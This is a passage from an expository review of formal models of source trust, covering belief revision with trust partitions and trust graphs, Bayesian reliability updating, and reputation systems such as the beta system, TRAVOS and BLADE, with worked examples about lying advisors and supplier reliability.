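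The receiver does not believe the adversary's report "my battery works," but it does believe "both batteries work," because that report describes the bright lamp, which has its own cell in the partition. The adversary can therefore use the second report to convince the receiver that the adversary's battery works.

Booth and Hunter call a revision method *manipulable* if a source can sometimes get a claim believed by reporting something else when reporting the claim itself would fail. They had already pointed out in their 2015 conference paper *Trust-Sensitive Belief Revision* that this can give agents an incentive to mislead. Being vaguer doesn't help the source, because a receiver that won't believe *p* when told *p* won't believe *p* when told "*p* or *q*" either. In the battery case, the adversary has to claim more than it wants the receiver to believe.

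Booth and Hunter reply that manipulability is "neither surprising nor undesirable". They argue that if we trust a source to draw certain distinctions, we also accept the consequences of those distinctions when we take in its reports.

If the lamp was bright, "Both batteries work" is true and gives the receiver more information than "my battery works" would. The receiver was right to insist on the fuller report.

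If the lamp was dim because the adversary's battery is dead, the reply fails. The adversary knows that "both batteries work" is false but says it anyway, and the receiver, which was too careful to accept a modest claim, believes it. The adversary can tell bright from dim, but it misreports which one it saw.

Still, manipulability in this sense is a poor measure of danger. A receiver that trusts the adversary about everything counts as not manipulable, because the adversary can get any claim believed just by making it. Booth and Hunter's receiver is manipulable but harder to fool. They are right to keep the method despite this result, but their argument doesn't show that it is safe against liars.

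No partition lets the receiver protect itself by believing the adversary's admission that the lamp was not bright while doubting the boast that it was. Booth and Hunter show that under any partition, the receiver takes a claim at face value if and only if it takes the claim's denial at face value. That is reasonable for competence, since anyone who can recognize a bright lamp can also recognize one that isn't bright, but not for honesty, because a liar usually prefers one of the two answers.

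In Demolombe's terms, partitions describe a source's competence but not its sincerity. Hunter's 2014 paper acknowledges that deceit needs different treatment, and that a receiver has little reason to believe any part of a message from a source it suspects of dishonesty.

### Learning what a source can judge

So far the receiver has known each source's competence in advance. In *Trust Graphs for Belief Revision* (Hunter and Tadey, 2022), the receiver works it out from the source's earlier reports that it has since been able to check. A *trust graph* gives a numerical weight to every pair of states. The higher the weight, the more the receiver trusts the source to tell those two states apart.

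All the weights start equal. If a report *p* proves true, the receiver adds 1 to the weight of every pair of states in which *p* holds in one state but not the other. If *p* proves false, the receiver subtracts 1 from those weights.

In one example, an agent inside a building sends messages to an absent agent about whether the lights are on in rooms A and B. The absent agent has checked four of these messages. "A is on" was right both times, "B is on" was wrong once, and "both are on" was right once.

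| Pair of states | Start | "A is on", right twice | "B is on", wrong | "Both are on", right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on / only A on | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Only B on / neither on | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both on / only B on | 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Both on / neither on | 4 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Only A on / only B on | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Only A on / neither on | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The two pairs that differ only in room B end with the lowest weights, as they should.

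The receiver then has to turn these weights into cells that don't overlap. If the source can't tell state *x* from *y* and can't tell *y* from *z*, all three belong in one cell, but grouping the low-weight pairs separately could put *y* in two. Hunter and Tadey therefore use the *minimax distance*. For each route through the graph from one state to another, the receiver finds the largest weight, and the distance is the smallest of these values. For example, the direct step from "both on" to "only B on" has weight 7, but the route through "only A on" has steps of weight 4 and 5, so the distance is 5.

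After this calculation, every pair of states that differs in room A is at distance 5, and the other two pairs are at 4 and 3. The receiver then picks a threshold and puts states in the same cell if their distance is at most the threshold. A threshold of 4 gives two cells, "A on" and "A off", so the absent agent trusts the source about room A but not room B. A threshold of 2 would mean full trust, and a threshold of 5 would mean none. The track record doesn't determine which threshold to use, though raising it from 4 to 5 here removes all of the source's influence.

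Suppose the absent agent believes that only the light in room A is on, and the source reports that only the light in room B is on. With a threshold of 4, the agent widens the report to include both states in which A is off. If it then changes as few beliefs as possible, which is the default in Hunter and Tadey's software, it concludes that both lights are off, accepting the report about room A but keeping its own belief about room B.

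#### Faults in the simple rule

Hunter and Tadey acknowledge in *A System for Updating Trust and Performing Belief Revision* (2023) that their rule for false reports can make a weight negative through repeated subtraction, which makes no sense for a distance. With the software's default starting weight of 1, two false reports are enough. They recommend a starting weight larger than the number of reports to come, but an agent in an open market can't know that number. The software also raises all the weights together so that the lowest is zero, which changes their position relative to a fixed threshold.

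The rule can also spread distrust from one subject to another. For users who are new to the method, Hunter and Tadey suggest a threshold of 1, so that the receiver believes a source except on topics where the source has been wrong. Suppose all weights start at 2, and a radio announcer wrongly says that it is sunny. The receiver subtracts 1 from the weight of every pair of a sunny state and a cloudy state, including pairs that also differ in humidity. A path through a cloudy state now links "sunny and humid" to "sunny and dry" in two steps of weight 1. All four states therefore fall into one cell, and the receiver ignores the announcer about humidity too, although the announcer has never been wrong about it. One correct report about humidity would make the receiver believe the announcer on that subject again.

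Size is another obstacle, because ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 states and more than half a million pairs of states. Hunter and Tadey's program can build a graph that large quickly, but they found revision with it prohibitively slow.

The program can also work without a threshold. It scores each state by how implausible the receiver finds it, then adds the state's distance from the nearest state that fits the report. The receiver believes that the true state is one of those with the lowest total. In one example, the absent agent scores "only A on" at 0 and "only B on" at 1, and the source reports that only B is on. The distance between these two states is 1, so both have a total of 1, while the other two states have totals of 7 and 11. The agent concludes that exactly one light is on, but not which one. This method lets an agent keep a firm belief when a weakly trusted source contradicts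 it, but it assumes that one unit of belief counts as much as one unit of trust.

#### Working out facts and competence together

Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Who's the Expert?*, infer competence by logic instead of counting. Suppose a reliable blood test shows that patient 1 has a condition. Dr. A says that patient 2 has it too, and Dr. B disagrees. The receiver then learns that Dr. A had said patient 1 did not have the condition, so Dr. A can't be an expert on it. If the receiver assumes that sources are experts unless it has evidence otherwise, it sides with Dr. B about patient 2. The order of the reports makes no difference.

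The receiver can infer a lot from a single mistake, but only because Singleton and Booth assume that sources are honest and that experts are always right. If Dr. A lied about patient 1, the receiver would wrongly attribute the lie to incompetence. If Dr. B is an expert but lies about patient 2, the receiver will believe the lie.

*Reasoning about Simultaneous Change in Trust and Belief* (Hunter, 2024) instead gives each source one overall score for reliability, whatever the cause of its errors. In one example, a receiver at a crime scene trusts Juan but not Alma. Alma says that someone forced the door and that there is a crowbar in the house. Juan says both claims are false. When the receiver sees a crowbar, it stops trusting Juan and starts trusting Alma, so it now believes her earlier report that someone forced the door.

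If Juan had started with a better score, the receiver would have kept trusting him despite his mistake. It would then trust both witnesses and take in their reports in order. Because Juan spoke last, it would believe that nobody forced the door, so the order of the reports matters again. Hunter says the accompanying software is suitable only for toy problems, and leaves combining this kind of trust with trust in a source's expertise to future work.

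## Judging the message and its source together

In Hunter's crime-scene example, the receiver saw the crowbar for itself and so learned which witness was wrong. Often a receiver can't check a report and can only judge the source by how plausible its message sounds. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, give the example of someone who says the Earth is flat. A listener who judges the speaker this way becomes very slightly more inclined to believe the Earth is flat, and trusts the speaker less.

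### One report, two changes

To weigh a report by Bayes' rule, the receiver needs to know how often the source is right. If it doesn't know, it can list the kinds of source it might be dealing with and find the probability of each kind together with each state of the world. Letting *H* stand for either "the claim is true" or "the claim is false",

P(*H*, kind | report) = P(*H*) × P(kind) × P(report | *H*, kind) / P(report).

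P(report) is the sum of the numerator over all the combinations. Multiplying P(*H*) by P(kind) assumes that, before the report, the truth of the claim is independent of the kind of source. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, consider this reasonable for most claims. One exception is the claim that people suffer from confirmation bias, which, if true, would make any human source less reliable.

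Suppose an advisor warns the purchasing agent that the pump supplier will go bankrupt this month, which the agent had thought 1% likely. The advisor might be honest (right 95% of the time), random (right half the time) or a liar (right 5% of the time).

| Kind of advisor | Probability before | Warning given and true | Warning given and false | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.60 | 0.0057 | 0.0297 | 0.13 |
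| Random | 0.30 | 0.0015 | 0.1485 | 0.54 |
| Liar | 0.10 | 0.00005 | 0.09405 | 0.34 |
| Total | 1 | 0.00725 | 0.27225 | 1 |

The first entry in the "true" column, for example, is 0.01 × 0.60 × 0.95. The two columns add up to 0.2795, so the probability of bankruptcy after the warning is 0.00725 / 0.2795, or about 2.6%. The probability that the advisor is honest drops from 0.60 to 0.13.

If the agent had been certain the advisor was honest, the same warning would have raised the probability of bankruptcy to 16%. But an honest advisor would give this warning only about 6% of the time, because bankruptcy is rare and honest advisors seldom make mistakes. A liar would give it 94% of the time. The warning is therefore much better evidence about the advisor than about the supplier.

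The agent should also trust the advisor's next report less. It expected the advisor to be right 72.5% of the time before the warning, and now expects 41%. If the advisor next makes an unrelated claim that the agent considers 50% likely, the agent should lower that probability to 41%.

### What a known liar is worth

Suppose the agent knows that an advisor is a liar who is right 5% of the time. If this advisor says the supplier is safe, the likelihood ratio for bankruptcy is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, the same as for a warning from an honest advisor. Either report raises the probability of bankruptcy from 1% to 16%. Merdes and colleagues call such a source *anti-reliable* and note that it still has a lawful relationship with the truth, which a random source does not.

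A known liar is as informative as an honest advisor only when the question is yes-or-no. If there are three possible answers, learning that one is false still leaves two. The liar must also be consistent, and one that notices the agent reversing its statements can start telling the truth. If the agent thinks an advisor is equally likely to be honest or a liar, and that an honest advisor is right as often as a liar is wrong, it learns nothing about the claim from the report.

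People sometimes treat a source as anti-reliable on very little evidence. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked 99 people to rate how convincing they found various claims, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and then to rate them again after learning who was making each claim. On a scale from 0 to 10, reliable sources such as a clinical nurse specialist raised the ratings by 1.8 points on average, while unreliable ones such as a drug addict lowered them by 0.7. In a repeat with 79 other people, reliable sources raised the ratings by 2.2 points and unreliable ones lowered them by 1.7. Participants who considered the unreliable sources merely random should not have changed their ratings, though some may have lowered them because they expected a sound claim to have a better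 advocate.

Collins and colleagues also asked separate groups to rate the sources before and after hearing a claim. Expected claims raised a source's rating by about half a point in both the original experiment and the repeat. Unexpected claims lowered it by 1.1 points in the original, but the repeat was inconclusive for these claims.

### When the receiver's own beliefs are wrong

Suppose the agent believes the supplier is safe, but the supplier is about to go bankrupt. An honest advisor will almost certainly say so, and the agent will cut its trust in that advisor (the probability that the advisor is honest) from 0.60 to 0.13. A liar will almost certainly say that the supplier is safe, and the agent will raise its trust in the liar from 0.60 to 0.78. The main objection to the method is that a receiver that judges sources by whether they agree with it will discredit honest sources whenever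 its own beliefs are wrong.

The agent is right to doubt the warning, as Bayes' rule implies, if the starting figures are sound. If one in 100 comparable suppliers fails, and advisors really do come in those proportions, fewer than three in 100 such warnings are true. The agent will wrongly doubt an honest advisor with real news, but such cases are rare. But if the 1% was a guess, or came from an earlier lie, the agent can't discover this from the calculation.

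Researchers in formal epistemology, the mathematical study of belief and evidence, have simulated receivers of this kind using two models. In the model that Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published in 2003, a source is either perfectly reliable or random. Erik Olsson's model of 2011 allows every degree of accuracy, from always right to always wrong. Olsson's receiver spreads its trust over the possible accuracies *x*, giving each a weight τ(*x*). If *M* is the average accuracy under those weights, and *h* is the receiver's probability for a claim, then hearing the source assert the claim has two effects:

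new *h* = *Mh* / (*Mh* + (1 − *M*)(1 − *h*))

new τ(*x*) is proportional to (*xh* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *h*)) × τ(*x*)

The second formula shifts weight toward high accuracies if the receiver already thought the claim more likely than not, and toward low ones if it didn't.

Now let a liar repeat one falsehood to a receiver that has no opinion about it and starts with a mildly trusting spread of weights, τ(*x*) = 2*x*:

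| Reports so far | Belief in the falsehood | Estimated accuracy of the liar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% |
| 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 80% | 70% |
| 3 | 90% | 75% |

A liar's first report changes the receiver's belief. Every later report then agrees with that changed belief, so the receiver trusts the liar more and more. Starting out neutral about the source doesn't help, because a receiver that starts at 50% on both the claim and the source's accuracy stays there, whatever it hears.

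#### Ten reports from one source

*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) tested Olsson's receiver in simulations, and Merdes and colleagues later added a receiver based on Bovens and Hartmann's model. Each receiver got ten reports on one claim from one source. The source's accuracy and the base rate (how often the claim was true) each ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and each combination ran 1,000 times. The score was the squared difference between the receiver's final belief and the truth. For comparison, one receiver assumed throughout that its source was right 66% of the time, and another knew the source's real accuracy.

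When the receivers began with no opinion about the claim, the two that learned about the source scored about the same as the one with fixed trust. All three failed when the source was wrong more often than right. Olsson's receiver can represent a lying source, but in these runs it could not learn that the source was lying.

Telling the receivers the true base rate helped only partly. Olsson's receiver then did noticeably better against liars, though its errors stayed large over much of the range. But when the claim was almost always true or almost always false, it nearly ignored the reports. With very accurate sources, it did worse than the receiver that never adjusted its trust, and worse than it had without knowing the base rate. The objection therefore applies even to a well-informed receiver, which mistakes good reports of unusual events for signs of a bad source.

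In the 2024 simulations by Hahn and colleagues, groups of 30 to 90 receivers observed the same world through evidence that was 55% to 75% accurate. Even without any communication, some groups of trust-adjusting receivers ended with at least one member more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and another more than 99.9% sure that it was false. No group with fixed trust did. The comparison is a little lopsided, since each receiver got only about five pieces of evidence on average. A receiver with fixed trust would need 11 unanimous reports to become that sure, while Olsson's needs seven. Still, becoming 99.9% sure of a falsehood after a handful of weak reports is a serious fault. (Receivers can also move apart just because they start with different opinions of a source, as Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, argue.)

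#### A shortcut that makes things worse

The problem comes partly from how these receivers store what they have learned. After the bankruptcy warning, the claim and the advisor's honesty are no longer independent: the advisor has a 79% chance of being honest if the warning is true, but only 11% if it is false. The simulated receivers keep only the overall probability of the claim and their overall trust in the source, and they treat the two as independent again when the next report arrives.

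Suppose the advisor investigates the supplier again from scratch and repeats its warning. An agent that kept all six numbers from the table raises the probability of bankruptcy from 2.6% to 3.6%. An agent that kept only the totals now considers the advisor wrong more often than right, so the second warning lowers the probability to 1.8%. Keeping only the totals also makes the result depend on the order in which reports arrive.

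Merdes and colleagues doubt that a real receiver can avoid the shortcut, because it would have to remember every report and recompute everything each time. That seems too pessimistic for one advisor and one claim, where the receiver only has to update the six numbers. But ten advisors of three possible kinds and ten yes-or-no claims make about 60 million combinations. They also object that in the correct calculation, learned trust has no separate effect on belief in the claim, because processing all the reports at once gives the same answer. This is true for a single claim, but the receiver can still use what it learned about the advisor to judge the advisor's next claim.

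Under the correct calculation, however, one doubtful advisor can't convince the agent by repeating its warning. Even if the advisor investigates again and again and gives the same warning each time, the probability of bankruptcy never exceeds 5.7%. A persistent liar would give the same warnings, and the agent initially considered honest advisors only six times as likely as liars.

### Agreement between doubtful sources

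Several independent advisors can overcome this limit. Suppose five advisors, each with the same 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 chances of being honest, random or a liar, separately warn of the bankruptcy. Each warning multiplies the odds of bankruptcy by 0.725 / 0.275, or about 2.6, so together they raise its probability from 1% to 56%. Five warnings from one advisor would raise it to only about 5%.

The agent's trust in the advisors also recovers. A single warning cut the probability that its author was honest to 0.13, but after five advisors agree, that probability rises to 0.49 for each. A sixth independent warning would raise the probability of bankruptcy to 77% and the trust in each advisor to 0.63, slightly above its starting value. An agent with a mistaken belief can therefore eventually change its mind about both the claim and the advisors, if enough honest advisors contradict the belief and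 the agent doesn't dismiss each one in turn.

Bovens and Hartmann's model makes it easier to see what agreement is worth. Let *r* be the chance that a source is reliable, and *a* the chance that an unreliable one makes this particular claim anyway. Each independent report multiplies the odds of the claim by

1 + *r* / ((1 − *r*) × *a*).

The multiplier is greater than 1 whenever *r* is above zero, so even a barely credible source adds some support for the claim. The multiplier becomes large when *a* is small, because a guesser would then be unlikely to make the same claim.

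Suppose one of 100 batches of pumps is defective, and the purchasing agent gives each of two advisors only a 30% chance of being reliable. An unreliable advisor picks a batch at random, so *a* is 0.01. When the first advisor names batch 37, the probability that this batch is defective rises from 1% to 31%. When the second independently names the same batch, it rises to 95%, and the probability that each advisor is reliable rises from 30% to 93%. Both probabilities rise this much because two advisors guessing at random would rarely pick the same batch.

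The agreement would be much weaker evidence if a rumor about batch 37 were already going around. If half of all unreliable advisors named that batch, the two reports would raise its probability to only about 3%. If the second advisor had copied the first, the agent should keep its estimate at 31%. Two colluding advisors can agree on any batch they choose.

In experiments by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, people's judgments of sources that reported an unlikely claim supported Bovens and Hartmann's model. The experiments covered independent sources and partly dependent ones, such as sources that share a background.

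### Barber and Kim's algorithm

Designers of software agents were working on the same problem in the early 2000s. In *Belief Revision Process Based on Trust*, Barber and Kim assume that no agent knows the truth about the whole system, because collecting that information centrally would take too many resources or be impossible. Each agent forms its beliefs from other agents' reports, taking into account how reliable each source is. It then compares each source's information with its resulting beliefs and revises its trust in the source according to how much they differ. In a later version, the agent can also use what other agents tell it about the source.

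Barber and Kim define trust as confidence in a source's ability and intention to deliver correct information. They describe reputation as an asset that a source earns through its dealings with others, and the prospect of losing it is supposed to keep the source honest.

They later tested the algorithm with measures from control engineering. After a change in the true value, they recorded how long an agent's belief took to get halfway there, how far it overshot, and how far off it remained once it settled. They found a trade-off between reacting quickly to changes and resisting noise. A designer could have agents revise trust from their own comparisons, from other agents' recommendations, or from both. Using both improved performance but required more computing and communication.

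A simple averaging rule (not Barber and Kim's own) shows why the trade-off is hard to avoid. Suppose an agent trusts a source at 0.9 and, after each bad report, moves its trust a fixed fraction of the way to zero. If the fraction is one half, a single misread date cuts trust to 0.45. If it is one tenth, trust falls only to 0.81, but if the source has become permanently dishonest, the agent needs six bad reports before its trust drops below one half.

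Comparing a report with the agent's updated belief is less circular than comparing it with the agent's prior belief, because other sources also shaped the updated belief. But if most of those sources are mistaken or colluding, the agent will adopt their view and trust the honest source that disagreed less.

### Waiting for the outcome

One reply to the objection is to judge sources only by reports that the receiver can later check, as in Hunter and Tadey's trust graphs. At the end of the month, the purchasing agent can compare the advisor's warning with whether the supplier went bankrupt, instead of with its own 1% estimate. The makers of a pregnancy test do the same when they count how often its results turn out to be correct.

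von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, raise a philosophical difficulty. This method treats the final observation as certain, but what justifies trusting that observation? Nobody directly observes a past pregnancy, only a belly or, later, a baby. They accept that the distinction is still useful in practice, because by ordinary standards people can know such outcomes. For the purchasing agent, counting the pumps that arrive is certainly a better check than asking another advisor whether they arrived. A more practical difficulty is that many claims never get a usable outcome. Hahn and colleagues mention the question of whether Oswald murdered Kennedy, and witnesses who testify in only one trial.

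For claims like these, a receiver could use a fixed, moderate level of trust. von Sydow and colleagues point out that a receiver with fixed trust of 0.66 will eventually reach the truth if it keeps getting independent evidence that is right more often than not, while one that adjusts its trust based on agreement can get stuck. However, the fixed receiver learns slowly and will believe a consistent liar. An agent could therefore adjust its trust in an advisor only when it can check the outcome, and not penalize the advisor just for saying something surprising.

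## Learning whom to believe from past reports

An agent that checks outcomes can estimate a supplier's reliability from the share of orders that arrived on time. If the purchasing agent has placed ten orders with a gasket supplier and eight arrived on time, the estimate is 80%. But the same method would give 100% to a supplier with a single punctual delivery, which is far too generous. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) uses a formula that accounts for short records, and many later methods build on it.

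### The beta formula

The gasket supplier has some true rate of punctual deliveries, *x*, which the agent doesn't know. Before the first order, the agent treats every value of *x* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *m* good outcomes and *n* bad ones, Bayes' rule gives each value a weight proportional to *x*ᵐ(1 − *x*)ⁿ. Statisticians call the resulting curve a *beta distribution*. Its average is

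expected reliability = (*m* + 1) / (*m* + *n* + 2).

Eight good deliveries and two bad ones give 9/12, or 0.75. One good delivery gives 2/3, and no deliveries give 1/2. The formula works as if the agent had started with one good and one bad outcome. Those two imaginary outcomes matter less as real ones accumulate, so 80 good deliveries and 20 bad ones give 0.79.

The narrower the curve, the more the agent can rely on the estimate. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) defines an agent's *confidence* as the share of the distribution that lies within a chosen margin of the average. With a margin of 0.1, ten deliveries give a confidence of 58%, meaning a 58% chance that the true rate is between 0.65 and 0.85. A hundred deliveries in the same proportion raise the confidence to 99%.

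The agent pools several advisors' experience by adding up their counts. If one advisor reports 8 good deliveries and 2 bad ones, and another reports 3 good and 5 bad, the total is 11 good and 7 bad, and the estimate is 12/20, or 0.60. Advisors with longer records therefore count for more.

The pooled estimate is as good as first-hand experience of all 18 deliveries only under strong conditions. The advisors must report truthfully and judge a delivery as the purchasing agent would. The supplier must treat all its customers alike, although it may well take more care over orders from customers it values. Jøsang and Ismail also point out that the same feedback must not be counted twice.

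### Dropping the reports that stand out

One way to deal with false reports is to assume that most advisors are honest and drop those that disagree with the rest. Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska added such a filter to the beta system in 2004. *A Detailed Comparison of Probabilistic Approaches for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, by Zhang, Şensoy and Cohen, explains how the filter tests each advisor.

Suppose four advisors have each had ten deliveries from the same supplier. Three each report nine good and one bad. The fourth lies and reports one good and nine bad. Together they report 28 good and 12 bad, which gives a pooled estimate of 0.69. The filter then computes a beta distribution from each advisor's report and checks whether the pooled estimate lies between that distribution's 1st and 99th percentiles. For the honest advisors this range runs from about 0.53 to 0.99, so they pass. The liar's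 range ends at about 0.47, so the filter drops its report, and the estimate rises to 0.875. Taylor, Barakat and colleagues note in *Reputation assessment* that the filter repeats the check on the remaining reports.

If two more liars send the same report as the first, there are three advisors on each side. The pooled estimate is then 0.50, which lies outside everyone's range, so the filter drops all six. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen in a simulated market with 90 buyers and six sellers. When half the buyers lied, the filter gradually came to label nearly every buyer dishonest, because each new rating narrowed the buyers' ranges.

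The filter can also exclude honest advisors who have little experience. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a seller has 500 good ratings and no bad ones, which puts the pooled estimate at 99.8%. An advisor with three dealings, all good, has a range that ends at about 99.75%, just below that estimate, so the filter drops the advisor even though its ratings are also all good.

Some honest reports differ from the majority because they contain information the others lack. In *An Efficient and Versatile Approach to Trust and Reputation*, Teacy, Luck and colleagues give the example of a supplier that fails only a few of its customers. Those customers are right to complain, but the filter removes their complaints. A supplier that has just entered the market is an even harder case, because nobody has dealt with it and every report about it must be invented.

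The majority filter has the advantage of needing no history. In Zhang and colleagues' market, where 30% of buyers lied, it identified liars much better than TRAVOS during the first ten days, before buyers had enough experience to judge one another.

### Scoring each advisor by what happened next

TRAVOS, a system Teacy and colleagues published in 2006, compares an advisor's earlier reports with what the agent later experienced. It does not use the advisor's agreement with other advisors.

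The agent first checks whether its own experience gives it enough confidence, say 95%, and consults advisors only if it doesn't. After 100 gasket deliveries, it wouldn't ask anyone about the gasket supplier, because misleading advice could do more harm than accurate advice could do good. It has no experience of the pump supplier, so its confidence in the starting estimate of 0.5 is only 20%, and it asks for advice.

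An advisor replies that the pump supplier has made eight good deliveries and two bad ones, which gives an expected reliability of 0.75. The agent checks what happened after this advisor's similar reports in the past. Identical reports would be rare, so TRAVOS divides the reliability scale into five equal bins from 0 to 1. The new report falls in the fourth bin, 0.6 to 0.8. The agent finds every earlier report from this advisor in that bin, whichever supplier it concerned, and counts the good and bad outcomes of its own later dealings with those suppliers.

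Suppose there were ten such dealings, seven good and three bad. The beta distribution for those counts has 54% of its weight between 0.6 and 0.8. TRAVOS uses this 54% as the *probability of accuracy*, ρ, of the advisor's new report.

Finally, TRAVOS shrinks the report toward ignorance. An agent that knows nothing has a flat distribution, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.289. TRAVOS moves the report's average and spread toward those values:

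adjusted average = 0.5 + ρ × (reported average − 0.5)

adjusted spread = 0.289 + ρ × (reported spread − 0.289)

It then works out what counts of good and bad outcomes would give that average and spread, and adds those counts to the pool in place of the ones the advisor claimed. The same report of eight good and two bad deliveries can have very different effects, depending on the advisor's record in the fourth bin:

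| Agent's outcomes after similar reports | Probability of accuracy | Adjusted average | Report counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.5 good, 0.3 bad |
| 7 good, 3 bad | 0.54 | 0.64 | 2.1 good, 0.8 bad |
| 70 good, 30 bad | 0.97 | 0.74 | 7.4 good, 1.9 bad |
| 2 good, 8 bad | 0.01 | 0.50 | Almost nothing |

An unknown advisor has little influence at first. Ten deliveries that it reports count for less than one that the agent has seen itself. Once an advisor has a long and accurate record, the agent gives its reports nearly full weight.

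Each bin has its own record, so an agent can believe an advisor's complaints and doubt its praise. For example, if an advisor takes money to recommend bad suppliers but describes all others fairly, its high ratings will have a poor record and its low ratings a good one. Booth and Hunter's partitions couldn't make this distinction, because they treat a claim and its denial alike.

TRAVOS can still judge an honest advisor inaccurate, however. If suppliers give the advisor better service than they give the purchasing agent, its truthful reports will lead the agent to expect too much, and TRAVOS will discount them. Ratings near the edge of a bin can also cause this problem. Suppose an advisor honestly rates a group of suppliers just below 0.8, the upper edge of a bin, and they deliver on time exactly 80% of the time. Half of the distribution will always lie above that edge, so the probability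 of accuracy will stay near one half however long the record grows.

#### Claiming thousands of dealings

When reports are combined by adding up counts, an advisor can easily gain influence by claiming more dealings. Teacy and colleagues show this with three beta distributions. The first represents about 540 good outcomes and 280 bad ones, an average of 0.66. Adding a second advisor's report of about 200 good and 200 bad lowers the estimate to 0.61. If the second advisor instead claims about 5,000 of each, its reported rate is still 50%, but the estimate falls to 0.51 and the first report has little effect on it.

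TRAVOS adjusts the spread instead of the counts because this cuts large claims much more than small ones. The 10,000 claimed outcomes shrink to about nine at a probability of accuracy of 0.5, and to about 220 even at 0.9. The drawback is that an honest advisor with 10,000 real dealings loses most of its evidence too.

### How TRAVOS performed

Teacy and colleagues tested the system in a simulated market of 101 suppliers, whose true reliabilities ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. There were 20 advisors. Honest ones passed on their counts unchanged, while liars reversed the expected reliability, so that 0.9 became 0.1. The agent had no direct experience of the suppliers, so it had to estimate their reliability from advice alone.

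The researchers measured how far the agent's estimates were from the truth, averaged over all the suppliers and 50 episodes. They compared TRAVOS with the majority filter and with an agent that always estimates 0.5, which is off by 0.25 on average. Advice that leads to a larger error than this is worse than no advice.

Both systems did better than guessing when no advisors lied and when half of them did. The majority filter can collapse when half the advisors lie, but only with many ratings per advisor, which may be why it didn't here. Whenever there were liars, TRAVOS did at least as well as the filter. TRAVOS's errors also fell as the agent gained experience with the advisors, while the filter's stayed the same because it doesn't learn from the past.

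With all 20 advisors lying, both systems did worse than guessing, though TRAVOS did less badly. The discounting table suggests that TRAVOS failed because it discounts each advisor separately, which is a weak defense against a large group that tells the same lie. Suppose a supplier is punctual only a quarter of the time, and 20 unfamiliar liars each claim it made eight good deliveries and two bad ones. TRAVOS counts each report as less than one delivery, but together the reports raise its estimate of the supplier's punctuality to 0.65. An agent that ignored them would have stayed at 0.5, which is closer to the true value of 0.25.

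Teacy and colleagues also tried noisy advisors, whose errors were random. When all 20 advisors were noisy, the majority filter did slightly better until the agent had about ten past dealings with each advisor. The researchers attributed this to the errors canceling out on average, which left the majority close to the truth.

In further tests, the agent could combine advice with its own experience of the suppliers. When half the advisors lied and there were only ten past dealings per advisor, the agent's error was temporarily larger than if it had used its own experience alone. Advice should never increase the error if the agent weighs it correctly, but ten dealings spread over five bins make about two per bin, which is very little evidence for telling a liar from an honest advisor. With 20 past dealings per advisor, advice no longer increased the error.

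TRAVOS is therefore weakest when the agent is new and most needs advice. A method that Zhang and Cohen had designed earlier tries to solve this problem by comparing advisors with the majority at first, then giving more weight to the agent's own record of them as that record grows. In Zhang and colleagues' market, it was the best of the three at detecting liars, both when 20% of the buyers lied and when 80% did. Its detection dipped at 40% because the agent was relying partly on a majority that had become untrustworthy.

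TRAVOS also assumes that advisors and suppliers don't change their behavior, which a patient liar can exploit.

### Correcting a biased report instead of discarding it

TRAVOS gives almost no weight to an advisor that reverses every report. This wastes evidence, since a known and consistent liar can be as informative as an honest advisor. *Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity, Deception and Change* (Regan, Poupart and Cohen, 2006) introduces BLADE, a system that interprets each advisor's ratings by estimating how likely that advisor is to give each rating after each kind of outcome.

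Suppose the purchasing agent knows a supplier that always delivers on time. An advisor has rated ten of this supplier's deliveries, nine as "unsatisfied" and one as "satisfied". The beta formula gives a 2/12, or 17%, chance that this advisor will rate a punctual delivery "satisfied". The agent has no data on how the advisor rates late deliveries, so it puts the chance of "satisfied" after a late delivery at 50%.

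The advisor now says that it was satisfied with a delivery from the pump supplier. If the agent initially thought the delivery was equally likely to be punctual or late, the probability that it was late rises from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.17), or 75%. A single rating like this can change the agent's estimate more as the agent learns more about the advisor's habits.

The agent doesn't need to know why the advisor rates this way. The advisor may be lying to keep good suppliers for itself, or it may care only about the condition of the goods, and the suppliers that pack most carefully may also be the slowest. BLADE handles both cases with the same calculation, whereas a system that only checks whether the advisor agrees with the agent would discard useful reports in both.

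Regan and colleagues tested BLADE with 20 advisors and 22 sellers. The buyer had dealt with 11 of the sellers and had to estimate the other 11 from advice. Liars always reported the opposite of what they had observed. As the share of liars rose from none to all, the errors of TRAVOS and the majority filter grew, but BLADE's stayed the same. When the advisors' ratings were noisy instead of reversed, BLADE did no better than the other two, because there was no consistent pattern to learn.

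The liars in this test were easy for BLADE to handle because each one reversed every rating. Regan and colleagues acknowledge a harder case, in which an advisor rates every seller consistently except the one it is colluding with. BLADE would learn to trust this advisor and then accept its lie about that seller. They reply that many other advisors will usually report on the same seller and outweigh the lie. That is reasonable in a busy market, but not for a seller rated only by advisors colluding with it. An advisor that chooses its lies to do the most damage is even harder to handle.

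#### Undoing exaggeration

Haghpanah and desJardins (2012), in *PRep*, assume a more specific kind of bias. An optimistic advisor changes some of the bad outcomes in its record to good ones, and a pessimistic advisor does the reverse. Each has a fixed rate of doing so, which the agent learns by comparing the advisor's report on one supplier with its own experience of that supplier. It can then correct the advisor's reports on others. For an optimistic advisor,

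reported good = actual good + rate × (total − actual good).

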